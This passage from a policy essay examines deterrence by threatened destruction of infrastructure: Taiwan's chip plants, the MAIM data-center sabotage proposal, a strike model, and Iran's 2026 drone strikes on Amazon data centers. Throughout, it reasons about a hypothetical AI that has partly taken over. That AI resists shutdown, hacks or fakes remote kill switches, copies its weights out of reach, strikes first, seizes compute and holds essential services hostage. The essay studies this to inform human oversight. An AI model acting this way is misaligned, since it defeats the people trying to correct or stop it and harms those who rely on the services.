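The Council on Foreign Relations' main objection is that nobody needs to destroy the plants, because China couldn't run them. The plants depend on equipment and support from a handful of American and allied suppliers, and Washington could forbid American companies to serve a plant under Chinese control. yam News' *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* (2026), a Taiwanese report, says Taiwan's economics ministry holds a similar view, that interrupted supplies and unstable power would soon stop the plants even if nothing hit them.

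McKinney thinks making this argument almost invites China to take TSMC. Given time, he expects Chinese engineers to find a good enough solution, as they did with an older kind of chip-printing machine. How much demolition would add to China's loss depends on how long China would need to restart the plants. If it could never restart them without foreign help, demolition would add nothing, since China would suffer the same loss whether or not Taiwan was willing to carry out the threat. If engineers could restart them in a few years, demolition would add several more years of loss, since China would have to replace the machines as well as learn to maintain them.

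For the same reason, it may be easier to threaten an AI with cutting off the supply of parts than with blowing up a plant. Nobody has to give an order to destroy anything, and workers can resume deliveries if the AI backs down. A cutoff would work slowly, though, because chips already installed would keep running.

### Disabling the machines from abroad

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that TSMC and the Dutch company ASML could disable TSMC's most advanced chip-making machines if China invaded. These machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the smallest transistors. Only ASML makes them, and each costs more than 200 million euros. According to Bloomberg's anonymous sources, ASML can shut them off remotely through its servicing and updates, and had reassured the Dutch government of this. ASML and TSMC declined to comment. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, had hinted at something similar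 in September 2023, when he told CNN that an invasion would leave the factory "non-operable".

McKinney saw the news as a modified version of his idea. He says the Dutch government practiced using the switch, but the Bloomberg story mentions only simulations of an invasion.

He prefers a remote shutdown to explosives because it could stop many machines almost at once and would be less likely to go off by accident. He also thinks the threat is more credible coming from a third party. ASML would lose a customer rather than its country's main industry, and its staff in the Netherlands would be out of reach of the invading troops. The sources did not say whether the machines would stay intact or whether ASML could turn them back on. If both were true, a shutdown would do Taiwan much less harm after a false alarm or a failed invasion, and people are more likely to carry out a threat when they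 can undo the damage.

But a reversible shutdown is also a weaker threat, because China could press the Netherlands to restore the machines or try to write its own software for them. McKinney says of demolition that "the less locked the outcome, the less effective the deterrent". The machines' need for upkeep may be a stronger safeguard, since Bloomberg's sources said the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts.

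The signal to disable the machines must also reach them. Fifteen fiber-optic cables connect Taiwan to the internet, and Chinese vessels have already cut the two that link the outlying island of Matsu to Taiwan. McKinney warns that China could cut the main cables before an invasion, and he judged the satellite service that Taiwan was acquiring in 2024 inadequate as a replacement. Engineers could instead make each machine stop unless it regularly received permission to continue, so that cutting the cables would shut down the plants. But an ordinary cable fault could then halt most of the world's supply of advanced chips, and China could cause such a fault without invading. Neither Bloomberg's report nor McKinney's article describes this design.

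An AI that had partly taken over might hack a remote shutdown switch. It might block the shutdown order, make tests falsely show that the switch worked, or take control of the switch and threaten to shut down plants that people rely on. A remote switch would therefore be much less useful against such an AI than against an army, unless it ran on equipment that the AI could not reach. Withholding spare parts is harder to subvert because people at a factory have to make and deliver them, though the AI could still deceive or bribe those people.

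### Dependence that shrinks when used

McKinney argues that American export controls weaken the threat, because the more China learns to do without foreign chips in peacetime, the less it would lose if a war cut them off. The United States and its allies refuse to sell China many advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Netherlands does not allow ASML to sell EUV machines to China, and in 2024 it began restricting the next-best type. China has responded by investing in substitutes. In 2023, Huawei released a phone with chips made on older ASML machines, which Bloomberg took as a sign that the restrictions had come too late.

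Export controls also make peace less attractive to China. In the earlier example, peace was worth 80 to China, and the threat worked if the chance of destruction was above 67 percent. Suppose 20 of that 80 came from buying Taiwan's chips. If controls cut the 20 to 15, the chance of destruction must be above 83 percent. If they cut it to 10, peace is worth no more to China than Taiwan without its plants, so the threat fails even if destruction is certain.

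McKinney adds that if China fails to develop substitutes, it may decide that the only way to get ahead in computing is to seize Taiwan's industry. The plants would then be worth more to China, which would also raise the threshold. McKinney does not weigh the lost deterrence against the other purposes of export controls, such as slowing China's military. But his argument shows a conflict between withholding something now and threatening to destroy it later. Switzerland largely avoided this conflict by letting the coal trains run until the last months of the war.

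People would face the same choice with an AI that had partly taken over. Rationing its electricity or chips might slow it down, but would also give it a reason to find supplies elsewhere. Keeping it well supplied might make the threat last longer, but the AI could grow stronger in the meantime.

### Official positions up to November 2026

Colby made his statements about destroying TSMC in 2023 and 2024, when he was outside government. In February 2024 he called disabling or destroying the company "table stakes" if China was taking over Taiwan. At his confirmation hearing in March 2025 he described Taiwan as an important American interest but "not an existential one" (Taipei Times, 2025). Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said at the hearing that Colby's views on Taiwan's importance seemed to have "softened considerably" (*To Consider the Nomination of Mr. Elbridge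 A. Colby*, 2026). O'Brien has also retreated, saying that only China would destroy the plants.

American leaders have since sent mixed signals about Taiwan. Lissner and Rapp-Hooper, in *A Recipe for Disaster in Taiwan*, report that in May 2026 President Trump called the island a "very good bargaining chip" with Beijing. Days later Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators that policy had not changed. If China doubts that the United States would fight, Taiwan has a greater need for a threat that doesn't depend on American troops, as McKinney and Harris originally argued.

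Taiwan's government has instead stressed how much its allies need the plants. In November 2026 Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States could not win the AI race without Taiwan, which he called "indispensable", according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). This strategy, known as the silicon shield, works only if the plants survive. Goldstein (2026) argues in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that chips should not draw the United States into a war with China. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) says belief in the shield has probably contributed to Taiwan's low defense spending.

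Beijing has begun offering inducements. In August 2026 a Beijing-based social media account on Taiwan affairs argued that after unification TSMC should keep control of its business and gain access to the mainland market, yam News reported. If Taiwanese engineers believed this would happen, they would have less reason to destroy their plants. An AI could make a similar offer to the people who operate its power stations and data centers.

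### The five conditions in Taiwan's case

Credibility is the condition the proposal meets least well, because the plants' owners would make the threat and would also lose the most if it were carried out. Switzerland could have managed without its tunnels more easily than Taiwan could manage without TSMC. The Swiss also let Germany believe that demolitions were ready when they were not, whereas Taiwanese officials have publicly denied any intention to destroy the plants.

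Taiwan seems better placed to reach its targets, since the plants stand on territory it controls. But an invasion might leave little time to act, and China would try to protect the plants it hoped to capture. A remote switch would let Taiwan act faster, but it would depend on communications that China could attack first.

China depended heavily on Taiwan's chips in 2020, but export controls have since given it a strong reason to become less dependent. The controls have also weakened assurance, because China cannot buy the best chips even if it leaves Taiwan alone. McKinney and Harris wanted to use diplomatic promises to make peace more tolerable for China. Chan answered that Washington was already making those promises, so repeating them would give China little new reason not to invade.

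The threat also weakens as chip production spreads beyond Taiwan. TSMC's planned investment in the United States reached 265 billion dollars in July 2026. The Trump administration wanted 40 percent of Taiwan's chip capacity to move there, which Taiwan's vice premier called "impossible" in February. Jacobs, in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, expects American plants to make only about 10 percent of the world's chips in 2030, so Taiwan will remain hard to replace for some years. With more plants elsewhere, the United States would lose less if Taiwan's were destroyed, and American leaders might be more willing to order their destruction. But if the threat were aimed at an AI that could buy chips from any of these plants, each new plant outside Taiwan would increase the share of production that survived, unless the host government joined the threat.

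## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and a model of strikes on data centers

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. Hendrycks was director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, governments threaten each other's AI projects, whereas Taiwan would have threatened its own chip plants. If one country made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might start with covert interference and go as far as physical strikes on data centers.

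The targets would be much the same as in a scorched-earth threat against an AI, but the threat would be against a government, and whoever made it would be destroying someone else's property.

### The case for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that if only one country had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, it could develop weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even overcome their nuclear deterrents. No promise to use it peacefully would reassure them. They consider the most dangerous step to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers and each generation builds the next. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. It could also produce a system that nobody controls, so even the leading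 country's allies would have reason to object. One aim of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is therefore to prevent an AI from partly taking over in the first place.

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible for now. The most advanced AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

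Sabotage takes away what the rival is trying to get, so MAIM is closer to deterrence by denial than by punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They give it the modest goal of holding off a dangerous race for some years until governments can build something more stable.

Several measures are meant to keep the threats from leading to war. Governments would agree on an escalation ladder, a sequence of steps from mild to severe sabotage, so that each side could recognize a warning. They would also discuss which kinds of AI development they could not tolerate and avoid hardening their data centers. Later they would add checks on compliance, such as tracking the location of chips and inspecting data centers. The proposal also calls for building data centers away from cities. Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that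 an attack on a remote site would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider conflict.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that supporters of MAIM should not want AI companies to adopt the strongest possible cybersecurity. Rivals who can see into a project and disrupt it with cyberattacks have less need for missiles. But an escaped AI could use the same weaknesses to break into data centers or copy itself out of them. Putting data centers in remote places avoids this drawback and would let people destroy an AI's machines with less harm to themselves, making their threat more credible.

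### Deciding when to act

Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development includes no event as hard to mistake as a nuclear attack. A country could approach superintelligence through many small increases in computing power, none of which would look like the moment to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that full automation of AI research is a clear enough line. David Abecassis, another critic, had argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft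 near NATO countries. Nobody has defined exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot one down, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if NATO countries never shot any down.

Both examples involve acts that are easy to see once they happen, whereas progress inside an AI company is hard to see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this its main objection. Wildeford and Delaney add that a rival could conceal a data center or spread its training over many sites, and that outsiders may misjudge what a system can do even if it is developed openly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Even if so, MAIM depends on governments knowing when to act. The inspections Hendrycks and Khoja recommend would help if governments agreed to them.

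*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three are about the trigger, the line the other side must not cross. The other side must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, and the threatener must be able to monitor the line and communicate it. For example, people could tell a partly victorious AI not to disable any country's armed forces. Monitoring that line would be much harder than communicating it, because the AI could prepare in secret and cross it only when it was too late to respond.

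MIRI's other conditions are that the threatener can and will act, that the penalty exceeds the gain, and that the other side responds to gains and losses. None of the seven conditions requires that the other side be safe if it complies. This matters less between governments, which can usually tell an attack on an AI project from an attempt to destroy the country. For an AI, the data centers may be nearly everything it has, so assurance that it will be safe if it complies matters more.

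### Reasons to defy the threat

A country that sabotaged a rival's AI project would risk retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which said the United States might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer the risk of future American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because governments would act before a rival's project succeeded. This answers Wildeford and Delaney's comparison with MAD, which deters through the threat of retaliation, but a saboteur would still have to fear how the victim might respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this problem to ease as governments come to see a bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival and sabotage as self-defense.

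Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If that also happened, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent. These figures are personal judgments, but they show how a series of fairly likely steps can be unlikely as a whole.

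*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a paper from the American policy research organization RAND, raised a more basic problem. A country would lose its AI program whether it halted development itself or a rival destroyed the program. Since the two losses are about the same, the threat gives the country little reason to stop.

Under the earlier formula, no threat works in this case. If superintelligence is worth 100 to a country, for example, the country might be left with 30 whether it gave up its program or lost it to sabotage. But Hendrycks and Khoja would aim the threat only at recursion and let countries keep developing AI by less risky methods. If that were worth 70, a chance of destruction above 43 percent would deter a country from pursuing recursion.

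If an AI had partly taken over and people ordered it to shut down, it would lose at least as much by obeying as by resisting, so threatening its data centers would achieve nothing. For the threat to work, people would have to let the AI keep something it valued. The threat could therefore limit how far the AI went, but it is unlikely to make the AI give up everything it had already taken.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a country that continued its AI project despite the threat. The country would have to spend money and time protecting the project, which would slow its research. If it also refused to negotiate, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions.

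### Hiding, hardening and striking first

A threat to destroy something gives its owner a reason to protect it. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could reject MAIM by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardening its data centers and making its progress hard for others to follow. A defender of MAIM, commenting below their article, agreed that such measures would appeal to a country that wanted to escape the arrangement. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that governments will instead agree to leave their projects visible and vulnerable.

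A government that saw a rival hardening its data centers might attack before the new sites were ready. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could push countries into early or mistaken attacks. They add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. They attribute these dangers to the race for superintelligence and say that MAIM would reduce them. That depends largely on the agreements, because without them every government under MAIM has a vulnerable project and a reason to attack its rivals' projects while it still can.

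Some RAND researchers would rather make AI infrastructure less vulnerable. If an attack would achieve little, no one needs to rush to launch one. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the network of companies, data centers and suppliers behind AI more resilient, drawing on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance.

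A data center that could survive an attack by a foreign government could also survive an attack by a government trying to take it away from an AI. Burying data centers and giving them their own power might keep the peace between countries, but it might also let more of them survive strikes against an AI that later took control of them. Staff inside could still turn off the machines unless the AI had locked them out.

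### How an AI might respond to the threat

An AI whose data centers were under threat would have its own reasons to strike first. The MAIM debate concerns governments, but the earlier formula gives a rough idea of how this would work for an AI. Suppose the AI again has E = 60 and a surviving share of a tenth, and that people would certainly carry out the threat unless the AI first disabled their means of doing so, for example by cutting the communications they would use to give the order. The AI then holds back only if it thinks such an attempt has less than a 56 percent chance of working.

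As before, weak assurance makes the AI more willing to gamble.

| AI's estimate of the chance that people strike even if it holds back | Chance of disabling their means above which it would attack |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56% |
| 25% | 41% |
| 50% | 26% |

People would make a similar calculation. If they saw the AI spreading to new sites or probing military networks, they might conclude that their threat would soon be worthless and carry it out early. The AI could anticipate this and act sooner still. Governments can reduce this danger between themselves by talking and inspecting each other's sites, but people could inspect an AI's data centers only if they knew which ones it was using, and the AI would have good reason to hide some.

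The AI could also respond by copying its weights to places people couldn't reach, which would be less risky than an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on hardening to reveal a rival's intentions, and satellites can photograph the construction of an underground data center. Copying a file leaves much less evidence, so an AI could spread with far less warning.

### How the strike model works

A quantitative model of attacks on American and Chinese compute estimates the damage from physical strikes, measured by how much they would delay a country in reaching superintelligence.

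The calculation starts from a target for effective compute, which combines the amount of computation available with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new method can train an equally good model with half the computation, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. The targets come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and correspond to stages of AI progress, such as AI that is better than human AI researchers and, later, superintelligence.

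Next, the model uses a forecast of world chip production and data from the research organization Epoch AI to estimate how much compute each country has and how it is distributed among large sites. China has about 14 percent of world compute in the underlying estimates. The model lowers this to 9 percent by the time of the attack, assuming that the United States will have partly blocked the imports, smuggling and remote access that China relies on.

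Another AI Futures Project model supplies the rate of algorithmic progress, which is faster when researchers have more compute. The strike model then removes some compute, recalculates when the country reaches the target, and compares that date with the original one.

There are three kinds of attack. A minimal strike hits either the largest data centers or the chip supply chain. A medium strike hits both. In a maximal strike, the attacker destroys 90 percent of existing compute, then 90 percent of new compute every month, and also attacks the supply chain.

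### What the strikes achieve

Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing compute delays the country very little. The amount of compute added each year is growing so fast that new machines soon provide more than was destroyed.

A simplified calculation, separate from the model, shows how this happens. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its total doubles every year. The table shows how much compute the country would have after various attacks, ignoring wear, repairs to the fabs and better algorithms.

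| Years after the attack | No attack | 90% of existing compute destroyed | Supply of new compute cut by 90% | Both | Both, and 90% of new machines destroyed on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 200 | 110 | 110 | 20 | 11 |
| 2 | 400 | 310 | 130 | 40 | 13 |
| 3 | 800 | 710 | 170 | 80 | 17 |

A country that lost 90 percent of its existing compute would be about ten months behind schedule after a year, but only two months behind after three years. If it lost 90 percent of its supply of new machines instead, it would be more than two years behind by the third year.

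In the model, the longest delay from attacking the supply chain is nearly ten times the longest delay from attacking the largest data centers. Few plants make or package the most advanced AI chips, and the model's author thinks destroying them would remove more than 90 percent of new compute for years. But such an attack works best early, because by the time there is strong evidence that a rival is close to superintelligence, the rival will already have installed most of the compute it needs.

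Attacking the data centers and the supply chain together does not lengthen the maximum delay much, but it keeps the attack useful for longer, because a country that has lost its existing machines depends more on new ones. Maximal strikes are far more effective than either, but the attacker has to keep hitting new sites for as long as it wants the delay to last, and would find it much harder to make peace.

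An attack in the last year before superintelligence gains no more than three years in any of the scenarios. Overall, the author estimates that hitting several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country would gain roughly one to five years. The author argues that China would find this almost impossible because it would have to destroy more sites than the United States would, with armed forces less able to operate far from home.

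The country under attack can also recover much of its loss by concentrating its remaining compute. In the model, the government gives the leading AI company 90 percent of the surviving compute and of any built later, and the company uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike.

An example with invented figures shows how a government could offset much of an attack's effect by giving the leading company most of the remaining compute. Suppose the company has 20 of a country's 100 units and, as in the model, its customers use 37 percent of them. That leaves 12.6 units for research. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of the country's compute and the government gave the company 90 percent of the rest, the company would have 9 units for research, or 71 percent of what it had before. If the attack destroyed only half of the country's compute, the company would have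 45 units, more than three times as many as before. A blockade of Taiwan could therefore speed up American AI research for a time, if it alarmed the American government into giving the leading company everyone else's machines.

### What the results depend on

The model's most important assumption is that the country keeps building at its original pace, which requires a government willing to finance new data centers and plants that can make the chips. The model's author admits that private investors and insurers might not want to pay for buildings that an enemy had just shown it could destroy, and that it is unclear whether governments would pay instead. If nobody paid, the country in the table's second scenario would stay at 10 units instead of rising to 110, and destroying data centers would do lasting damage even if the chip plants were untouched.

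The model also assumes that the strikes succeed. The user chooses what share of compute is lost, and the calculation starts from that share regardless of how many sites the attacker would have to hit. The model covers only attacks on compute and its supply chain, and it does not estimate the effects of a war that might follow.

The three-year limit depends heavily on the forecast that AI will speed up its own improvement. As long as researchers can run experiments on the surviving machines, algorithms keep getting better and the country needs fewer chips to reach its target. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) offers some support for this, since its framework starts from the observation that a demonstrated AI capability becomes cheaper to reproduce as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. But that observation is about catching up, whereas the strike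 model is about reaching a capability for the first time. If research slowed more sharply without compute, or automated research produced smaller gains than the forecast implies, the delays would be longer.

The length of a delay is also an incomplete measure of what a country would lose. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025, so a strike that set the leading country back a year could put it in second place. Governments that care mainly about staying ahead might find even a short delay frightening, unless they expected to hit back and delay their rival as much. The proposal requires only some years in which to negotiate, and a delay of one to three years might provide them. The model's author doubts that the time would be of much use, because an attack would push the damaged country to move its AI research into hardened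 sites under military control and would make cooperation on safety less likely.

### A setback for a project and a setback for an AI

The strike model is about when a government's project would finish training a sufficiently powerful system, but an AI that has partly taken over has already been trained. Delaying a training run would stop it from building a better successor for a while without removing it. An attack would reduce its capacity to run copies of itself, so it could do fewer things at once, such as breaking into networks, managing companies or deceiving officials.

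The AI's loss could therefore be much worse than the delay figures imply. An attack that destroyed 90 percent of its machines would immediately cut its capacity to a tenth. That would matter little in a race between countries if new machines replaced the lost ones within a year or two, but in a struggle for control, people could use that time to find the AI's remaining copies, restore their own communications and replace compromised software. However, the AI might need only a few machines to survive and wait.

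The AI's recovery would depend on whether people went on building data centers and making chips. In the model, companies order replacements, fabs make them and workers install them because they want their country to win. Few people would knowingly do this for an AI that had attacked them. If nobody built anything the AI could get hold of, its compute would not recover from 10 units and would decline as machines failed. The model's main result about data centers would no longer hold, because no new machines would replace the old ones.

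The refusal to build would have to be nearly complete, though. In the simplified calculation, planned construction adds 300 units over two years and 700 over three. An AI left with 10 units would return to 100 within two years if it obtained 30 percent of the new machines, and within three years if it obtained 13 percent. It could get them through front companies, hacked data centers or a government that thought it could profit from the others' restraint. The countries making the threat would therefore need some control over compute in countries that had not joined them.

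In the model, the country whose fabs are destroyed still needs many more machines. Destroying fabs would be less useful against an AI that already had machines, because its installed chips would probably last long enough for it to look for another source. It would be more useful for preventing the AI from rebuilding after an attack on the data centers.

An AI might also concentrate compute as a government would. Suppose it was secretly using 5 of a country's 100 units of compute when people destroyed 90 at random. On average it would have half a unit left. If it could then seize most of the surviving machines, it would have more compute than before the attack, and the companies and hospitals that had been using those machines would have less. People could prevent this by turning off the remaining machines, but that would further harm everyone who needed them.

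The model's finding about recovery also affects how much people would lose by carrying out the threat. If a country can replace most of its lost compute within a few years, the strikes would be less ruinous, at least for computing, and the threat is easier to believe. But any copy of the AI that survived could try to use the new machines. People would have to find every surviving copy, keep the AI off the new machines or delay rebuilding. They could therefore lose much more than a few years of computing, and an AI that knew this might doubt that they would carry out the threat.

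## The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers in March 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The next day Iranian drones hit data centers run by Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power and storage. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that analysts believe this was the first deliberate bombing of data centers in a war. The strikes are the best evidence so far of how destroying data centers affects the people and software that rely on them, although they were not a scorched-earth threat, because Iran was attacking other people's property.

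### What the drones hit

Drones struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another drone exploded near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) quotes Amazon's notices, which listed structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting.

Each region of Amazon's cloud has at least three zones, which are separate groups of data centers within 100 kilometers of each other, so that if one zone fails the others can take over. The strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three zones at once. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, this had never happened before, and recovery plans that relied on the other zones failed. The third zone kept running, but some of its services had problems because they depended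 on the damaged zones.

StatusGator (2026), a company that monitors cloud services, counted 92 services whose operators publicly acknowledged disruption, though not all of them failed completely. Adevărul's *Atacurile cu drone paralizează serviciile bancare din Emirate*, a Romanian report based on CNBC's, lists the ride-hailing app Careem and the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay among those affected. Several large banks also had trouble with their apps or phone lines, but in the first days it was unclear whether the damage to Amazon's data centers was the cause.

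Careem was fully back by 3 March, but the data centers took far longer. Amazon first estimated that restoring power and connections would take at least a day. On 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in one of the UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). It was still working on the other two.

The Bahrain region was disrupted again in March and damaged further in April, and it was still offline in the autumn. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Amazon had run out of ways to recover data that customers had not moved out before the region went down. Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027 and gave no date for restoring full service in either country.

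### The threats that followed

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, by two researchers at the British defense think tank RUSI, says Iran was highly unlikely to have known whether the sites did any military work. It suggests that Iran wanted to harm America's Gulf allies, learn what the sites supported and disrupt daily life.

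Iran published its target lists after the first strikes. On 11 March the Iranian news agency Tasnim listed cloud facilities of Google, Microsoft and Oracle. At the end of the month the Revolutionary Guard named 17 American companies, including Apple and Meta, and the Emirati AI company G42. An article republished by Georgia Tech (2026) says that a drone reportedly struck an Amazon data center in Bahrain on 1 April, and that Iranian state media claimed a strike on an Oracle site in Dubai the next day.

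In October, Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran would hit American data centers and AI sites across the region if it were attacked again (Press TV, *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets*, 2026). The speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned Gulf governments and investors not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that aided attacks on Iran. In November, Rezaei repeated the threat in remarks to CNN and predicted an American economic crisis worse than that of 1929. *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen, 2026) notes that he offered no evidence that Iran could do so much damage.

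President Trump said in November that a return to war was "highly unlikely", but there is no sign that the threat to data centers was the reason.

### How firms and governments responded

Work on more than 100 billion dollars' worth of AI projects in the Gulf has continued without broad stoppages, according to EnterpriseAM, although insurance costs have risen sharply. In July the US government widened the UAE's access to advanced chips, letting G42 and eight American companies use them there without export licenses, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than 10 billion dollars in Gulf technology by 2030, of which 2 billion was new.

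Tahir Gok, a consultant on digital infrastructure, has heard from international developers that their boards are more cautious about committing more money to the Middle East. OpenAI was expected to use a fifth of a huge campus in Abu Dhabi, but Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that nobody had signed a lease by September. It is hard to say how much the threats contributed to the boards' caution or the lack of a lease, because the boards had also seen the strikes themselves, and Gok says that companies are waiting to see whether Gulf data centers can attract enough customers.

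The clearest changes have been protective. An Oracle executive told The National that the company was adding sites in the UAE and Saudi Arabia but was reluctant to say where they all were, because of "bad actors" (*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026). The UAE is considering spreading part of the Abu Dhabi campus across the country, though the first phase, already under construction, would stay where it is. G42 and the Saudi company Humain have promised to harden their data centers but have given no details. Analysts mention cheap options such as nets and jamming equipment, and expensive ones such as missile defenses or underground sites. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, warns that such protection makes building in the Gulf less profitable.

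Secrecy about locations would also make it harder for people to threaten an AI that later gained control of the sites. The RUSI researchers note that cloud companies do not publish who their customers are or where each one's work runs, and the work can move between sites. Governments might therefore need the companies' help just to find out which buildings mattered.

The Gulf also offers some evidence on whether investors would pay for new data centers after an enemy had shown it could destroy them, which the strike model left open. Investors there mostly did. But Iran damaged only a few sites, and Gulf state funds are paying for much of the construction. Investors might react differently to a campaign meant to destroy most of a country's data centers.

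### Why the work could move

Within days of the strikes, Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions. In its notice *AWS Outage* (2026), Red Hat, a software company with services on the damaged sites, recommended restoring from backups, "ideally in Europe". Amazon said most customers were running elsewhere by September. They had restored backups or copied data they could still reach.

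A program is a set of files that will run on any suitable machine. Destroying a building destroys its machines and any data that has no copy elsewhere, but a program with a copy in another country can start again there. This is why some apps were back within days while the buildings were still out of action months later.

Moving had several limits:

- Copies: customers were responsible for their own remote backups, and those who kept data only in the worst-hit zone lost it.
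- Space: the destination needs spare machines. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, that losing several data centers in a zone could leave too little capacity for all the work.
- Connections: a limited number of fiber-optic routes link the Gulf to the rest of the world, and damage to them could make it hard to move work abroad.
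- Law: some organizations, such as banks, need a regulator's approval to run their systems abroad. Oracle's customers are discussing "digital embassies", which would let a government move its cloud to another country while keeping legal control over it.

An AI that had partly taken over would probably overcome some of these limits more easily than a bank would. It could copy its weights abroad before anyone attacked, and it would have no reason to wait for a regulator. Finding enough computing capacity could be harder for it than for a bank, because a large model needs specialized chips, which are scarcer than the machines that run a payment app. It might have to take those chips from other users.

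Amazon has 39 regions. If an AI had spread its work evenly among them, losing both Gulf regions entirely would have left it with about 95 percent of its capacity. With that surviving share in the earlier formula, no threat to the two regions would deter the AI with E = 60, and the AI with E = 95 would hold back only if it thought the destruction almost certain. The regions differ in size, so the 95 percent figure is only illustrative, but it shows that a threat against one part of the world might achieve little.

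### What people lose when shared data centers fail

Bahrain had moved about 85 percent of its government data to Amazon's cloud region in the country, according to company material cited in DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*. For a government in that position, losing the region could be anything from an inconvenience to a disaster, depending on what it had copied elsewhere.

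The Gulf outages were fairly short because data centers in the rest of the world were intact and had spare capacity. A larger attack would leave less of it. As an invented example, suppose the world's data centers have 100 units of capacity and 80 are in use. If an attack destroys 10 units, all the work can in principle move to the remaining 90. If it destroys 50, 30 units of work have nowhere to run, and people would have to decide which hospitals, banks and companies went without.

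People therefore face a tradeoff in how much destruction to threaten. Destroying a few cloud regions would do little harm to them or to a well-prepared AI. Destroying enough regions to leave the AI with nowhere to move would also leave people's own services with nowhere to move.

Governments might also have trouble predicting which services they would lose by carrying out the threat. The RUSI researchers say most states do not know in detail which of their critical services depend on which cloud data centers. A government might therefore hesitate, or might destroy a data center and only then learn that its hospitals had relied on it.

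### An AI that withholds essential services

An AI could use the same dependence against people. If it ran payment systems, hospital records or freight scheduling, it could threaten to shut them down unless people left its data centers alone. No AI is known to have done this, so what follows is inference.

Since the strikes, Oracle's customers in the region have wanted to know who holds the "big kill switch", meaning who could turn off the services they depend on. If an AI controlled the software of a large cloud company, it would have that power over the company's customers.

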